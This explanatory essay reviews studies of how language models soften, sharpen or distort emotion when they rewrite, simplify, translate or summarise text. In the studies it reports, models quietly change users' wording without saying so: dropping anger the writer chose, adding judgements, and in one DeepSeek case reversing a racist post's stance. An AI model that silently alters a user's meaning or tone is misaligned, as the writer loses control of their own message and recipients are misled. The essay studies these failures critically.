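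The size of the reduction is less certain because the classifier has six emotions and no neutral category. When a text loses its anger, the classifier must assign that probability to other emotions. Much of it went to joy, which rose from 0.37 to 0.45 in cool mode although the news was no happier. The sentence of background may also lower the score by diluting the rest, so cool mode's wording isn't necessarily milder than balanced mode's.

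Inoshita checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Their average embedding similarity to the originals was 0.85 in balanced mode and 0.83 in cool mode. Another program found that 1.9% of the balanced rewrites and 3.6% of the cool ones contradicted the originals. The drop in stimulus was almost unrelated to the similarity score (a correlation of about −0.04), and Inoshita concludes that a system can control intensity and meaning independently.

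Neither check can support that conclusion. Embeddings change little when the emotion in a text changes, and a milder claim doesn't contradict a stronger one, so a rewrite that dropped a justified condemnation would pass both checks. The design does protect readers by letting them open the original article.

Microsoft's Notepad, the basic text editor in Windows, can also rewrite a text in a formal, casual, inspirational or humorous tone. Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026), in *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, suggest using such tones to make abusive posts less harmful. They had Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, imitate the four tones on about 30,700 hateful or toxic texts. A classifier then assigned each text one of six emotions before and after. Each emotion has a fixed position v on three scales: how pleasant it is, how agitated, and how much in control the person feels. The Emotion Drift Index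 (EDI) is the average squared distance between the two positions:

EDI = average of ‖v(emotion after) − v(emotion before)‖²

| Tone | Hateful posts: emotion changed (%) | EDI | Toxic comments: emotion changed (%) | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 58 | 1.01 | 57 | 1.12 |
| Casual | 60 | 1.00 | 66 | 1.24 |
| Inspirational | 63 | 1.40 | 76 | 1.82 |
| Humorous | 63 | 1.12 | 71 | 1.33 |

The inspirational tone turned 86% of the angry toxic comments into happy ones. Hasan and colleagues say these comments kept their meaning, but they did not measure this, and it seems unlikely for most of the comments.

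The index also can't measure softening within an emotion. If a rewrite turns fury into mild irritation and the classifier labels both "anger", the drift is zero. It also doesn't record the direction of a change, so a calm post that becomes angry counts the same as an angry post that becomes calm. In the formal tone, about 15% of the hateful posts originally labelled happy, perhaps because they were gloating, were labelled angry after the rewrite.

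### Keeping the feeling while simplifying the words

Lowering a text's emotional intensity is probably easier than keeping it the same while changing everything else. Bezobrazova, Sokova and Orăsan (2026), in *Emotion-aware text simplification of user generated content using LLMs*, tried to preserve intensity while simplifying text for adults with intellectual disabilities, many of whom use social media but find emotional posts hard to follow. They had GPT-4o simplify 4,947 Reddit comments, with the instruction "Preserve the same emotion. Do not soften or exaggerate the emotion."

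A classifier assigned the same emotion to 72.5% of the comments before and after simplification. Joy and surprise changed least often, while anger, disgust and neutral labels changed more often. Some of the changes may be the classifier's own errors, since it matched human labels for only about 71% of the original comments and 59% of the simplified versions.

The instruction didn't stop GPT-4o from removing strong language. Swear words or sensitive terms such as "kill" appeared in 314 of the original comments but only 31 of the simplified versions. "Pretty fucking scary" became "really scary", and the classifier counts the emotion as preserved because it is still fear. GPT-4o also turned an apparently angry comment about a "quality shit post" into praise for a funny post. Bezobrazova and colleagues count this as lost anger, but on Reddit a "shitpost" is a deliberately silly post, so the commenter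 may have been amused.

GPT-4o also made some comments harsher. It changed "It's how the government treats them" to "The government treats them badly", which adds a judgement. On a smaller set of comments, ChatGPT 5 added a sentence such as "I feel afraid" to 58% of its versions. It still did this, though less often, when the prompt no longer asked it to name the feeling. DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote "Fuck my life", which people often say about a minor annoyance, as "Feeling hopeless. Everything is going wrong for me."

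The worst error reversed the writer's stance. DeepSeek simplified a three-word racist post about a brown woman to say that someone was calling her a bad person, and added "I am angry and upset", which makes the writer seem to object to the racism. A reader who relies on simplified posts to judge whether a stranger is safe to talk to would be misled. The researchers didn't show any versions to people with intellectual disabilities, so nobody knows which ones they would find clearer.

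### When a milder message helps its writer

In an advertisement for Apple's writing tools, someone writes a furious message about a stolen pudding and then makes it friendly with a tap.

*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the benefits with a game in which the player works in human resources and must solve problems by email. In one scenario, a new engineer asks for a private office that company rules don't allow. One player replied "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem". GPT-4o plays the recipients and also judges whether each email achieved its aim.

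Players passed 23.5% of the time. When models rewrote the players' drafts, the emails became more formal and empathetic, and many did better. In the office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed about 40% of the time when they wrote the email themselves and nearly 100% when they rewrote a player's draft.

Warmth alone doesn't explain this, because the models' own emails were also warm but did less well. The researchers also rated tact from 1 to 7. In this scenario, a tactful email describes the attractions of an open office, and a less tactful one offers consolations such as noise-canceling headphones. The emails GPT-4o favored most scored between 3.2 and 3.8 for tact. The players' drafts averaged 3.0, Claude's own emails 4.3 and its rewrites 3.9. Rewriting may have worked better because the model improved the draft's tone and the draft kept the model from saying too much.

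All the readers were models, though, and in the office scenario the judge was told to give the engineer's real thoughts less weight than whether he was convinced. An email could therefore pass even if the simulated engineer privately resented it. The best evidence on human readers is the study by Röttger and colleagues, in which writers with AI help seemed friendlier and less angry.

Even within the game, a softer tone wasn't always better. In the hardest scenario, the player writes to a young man who lost his job for poor work and whose father, a major investor, wants him rehired. Under the scoring guide for tact, emails lose points for being too gentle, because that makes his mistakes seem minor. With GPT-4o as judge, rewriting helped least in this scenario.

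Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a customer complaining to a bureaucratic company may have to use very strong words to get through. But when they asked a Qwen model to make emails as cold and informal as possible, it failed until they showed it some of the players' curtest emails. Even with the examples, the model gave the wording of such emails a far lower probability than its own attempts. A user who wants a blunter message may therefore have to write the blunt parts.

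Some writers want to hide their feelings from software, such as a program an employer uses to monitor staff moods. According to *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy*, one classifier recognized the emotion in every angry text before rewriting, in 60% after Apple's Professional mode rewrote them, and in 40% after its Friendly mode did. On a second collection, made of lines of dialogue, the figures after rewriting were only 17% for Professional and 20% for Friendly. The Concise mode hid very little of the emotion.

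The test used 40 texts per emotion, so the percentages are rough. The classifiers were trained only on ordinary text, and training them on polished examples, as Chen and Chen did, might recover part of the signal. The protection also hides the writer's emotion from people the writer might want to reach, since a friend or a doctor gets the same calm text as the employer.

### Messages that pass through several models

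A message may pass through several models before anyone acts on it. Suppose the tenant's assistant polishes the complaint about the heating, and the letting agent receives "I have not yet received a reply and may otherwise need to contact the council." The agent's software summarizes this as "Tenant requests heating repair this week", which is shortened to "One heating repair outstanding" in the manager's weekly digest. Each version is a fair account of the one before, but the manager does not know that the tenant has written three times and is about to go to the council.

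Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied repeated rewriting in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave a model a human-written text, passed its output to a fresh copy of the model with the same request, and did this 50 times. They used 20 starting texts, six models and three requests: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

Toxicity fell to almost zero within a few steps, whatever the starting text. Positivity, as scored by VADER, stayed much as it was when the request was to rephrase, but changed more under the looser requests. To compare these patterns, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set of chains:

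score after 50 rewrites = I + s · (score at the start)

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process makes the score converge to I / (1 − s), and 1 − |s| measures how strongly each pass pulls the score toward that value. For example, if I is 0.02 and s is 0.1, the score converges to about 0.02. After one pass, a text that starts at 0.9 scores 0.11 and one that starts at 0.1 scores 0.03, so a vicious text and a slightly rude one become hard to tell apart. If s is 0.8, 80% of the original difference remains after one pass.

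They also compared two chatbots with their base models, which comes close to testing whether safety training causes models to soften insults. Both versions settled at about the same low toxicity, but the chatbots seemed to tend toward that level more strongly. Chatbot training may therefore strengthen a tendency the base model already has, although two pairs of models aren't enough to be sure.

Softening doesn't necessarily build up with each rewrite. If each rephrasing kept 70% of an angry tweet's distance from neutral, only 34% would remain after three. But positivity mostly persisted over 50 rephrasings, which suggests that a model changes a text less once it is in the model's own style. The starting texts included scientific abstracts, which express little emotion, so this may not apply to furious emails.

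Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated English texts into another language and back as many as 100 times and measured whether the facts stayed the same. News articles lost accuracy about five times as fast through Thai as through French. When each round went through four other languages, only about 5% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds.

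The main example begins with a lorry driver fined because his load fell off and wrecked a passing car. By the second version, "writing off" the car had become the milder "causing damage" to it. By the tenth, a bus had been fined instead, and by the fiftieth, the bus was getting compensation and there had been an explosion. Repeated translation can therefore make a text either more or less dramatic, whereas repeated paraphrasing reliably made texts less toxic.

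A stricter request to preserve the meaning kept more of the facts, and so did a low temperature, a setting that makes the model choose its most likely words. At the lowest temperature, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When a model always chooses the most likely word, repeated rewriting usually ends in one fixed text or a short cycle of texts. Most of the damage may therefore happen in the first rewrite or two, and an ordinary email is unlikely to go through more than that.

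Researchers have since also studied repeated processing of images and computer code, according to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026). Nobody seems to have tested a chain that polishes, translates and then summarizes a text, or measured how angry or urgent the text still sounds after each step. Software can avoid much of the problem by passing the original along with each new version, so that the manager's digest is based on the tenant's own words rather than a summary of a polished copy.

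### What developers ask of their models

Under versions of the Model Spec from 2025, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, models should carry out most requests to transform text that the user supplies, such as translating or paraphrasing it. The result is treated as the user's content, not the model's opinion. By this standard, a model that declines to translate an insult is usually making a mistake.

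Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has an example closer to polishing. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want changes to its substance, so Claude shouldn't make them. The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions and to care about their long-term well-being. These aims can conflict when a user wants help with a furious email to their boss. Respecting the user's decision would mean leaving the anger alone, but caring about their well-being might mean gently warning them before they send it.

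### An angry message and the words "polish this"

Suppose the tenant pastes the heating complaint into a chatbot and types "polish this". One view is that the request invites a calmer text. Someone who is happy with an angry message can just send it, and a friend who looks over an angry email often suggests toning it down. A message that is too mild is also easier to correct than one that is too harsh, because the writer can send a stronger one later but can't take back an insult.

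The other view is that the tenant chose the anger and only wants help with the writing. Many people ask for help because English is their second language or because they find spelling hard, and they have as much right to be angry as a fluent writer. If the tool calms every message, the people who depend on it most will always sound less upset than they are.

Writers seldom edited the AI's paragraph in the study by Röttger and colleagues, so a tool's default changes will usually reach the reader. Writers may leave a text alone because they like it or because they don't notice what changed. To test whether they approve of a change in tone, researchers could show people two polished versions of their own angry message, one calmer and one with the anger intact, and ask which they would send. They could then ask the recipients how they would respond to each.

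The answer may also depend on the kind of message. In the **complaint**, the fact that this is the tenant's third message, the agent's failure to reply, the deadline and the warning about the council all matter to the outcome, so a polished version should keep them at full strength. "Fix it this week or I go to the council" is already clear and needs no polishing. "You lot can't even be bothered to reply" is harder to polish, because it may irritate the agent but also says that the silence is the agent's fault. "You haven't replied to either of my earlier messages" keeps the blame without the rudeness, and the tenant might prefer it, but the model should still point out the change.

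Suppose a user asks a model to polish a threat to a neighbor: "Park across my drive again and I'll put your windows through." If the model polished it faithfully, it would be helping to write a threat of violence. A softer version, such as "I may have to take further action", is safer for everyone if the writer was only venting. If the writer meant it, the neighbor loses a warning and possibly evidence for the police. The model could instead say openly that it won't polish the threat and offer to write a firm request without it. The writer then has to decide whether to give up the threat. A model summarizing incoming messages for the neighbor should quote the threat word for word.

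Softening is hardest to justify in a **plea for help**. Someone writes, "mum i cant do this anymore, havent slept since tues, pls just ring me". A polished version might read, "Hi Mum, I've been finding things difficult lately and haven't been sleeping well. Could you give me a call when you get a chance?" The spelling is better, but the mother may wait until the weekend to call. Chen and Chen found that polishing mostly preserved signs of distress and, on average, made messages sound more distressed, so this may be rare, but it would be serious when it happened. The best edit is probably to correct the spelling and leave the rest, and a considerate assistant would also ask whether the writer is all right.

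One way to handle all three is to make minimal edits unless the user asks for more. This works well for spelling and grammar, and the grammar-only request removed almost nothing in Chen and Chen's tests. But minimal edits disappoint a user whose message is confusing and needs reorganizing.

Marking deleted and added words lets the writer see what the model has changed. The marks are easy to read when the model has changed a tenth of the text, but not when it has rewritten every sentence. For heavier edits, a short note would be more useful, such as "I took out 'you lot can't even be bothered' and made the warning about the council less definite." The writer can then object to either change without comparing the texts line by line. The note has to be accurate, though, and it will leave out any softening the model fails to detect.

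The model can also ask, "Do you want this to stay as angry as it is, or shall I calm it down?" Asking before every email would be a nuisance, so it should ask only when the draft contains strong feeling and the request doesn't make clear whether to keep it. Or it could offer both versions, clearly labelled, which takes a little more reading but lets the writer compare real sentences instead of guessing what "calmer" will mean.

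When an assistant sends messages by itself and the user isn't there to answer questions, it should stay close to the user's own wording, and the recipient should be able to see the original. Someone who asks an assistant to "tell the agent I'm furious about the heating" has chosen the tone, so "The tenant would appreciate an update" doesn't pass the message on.
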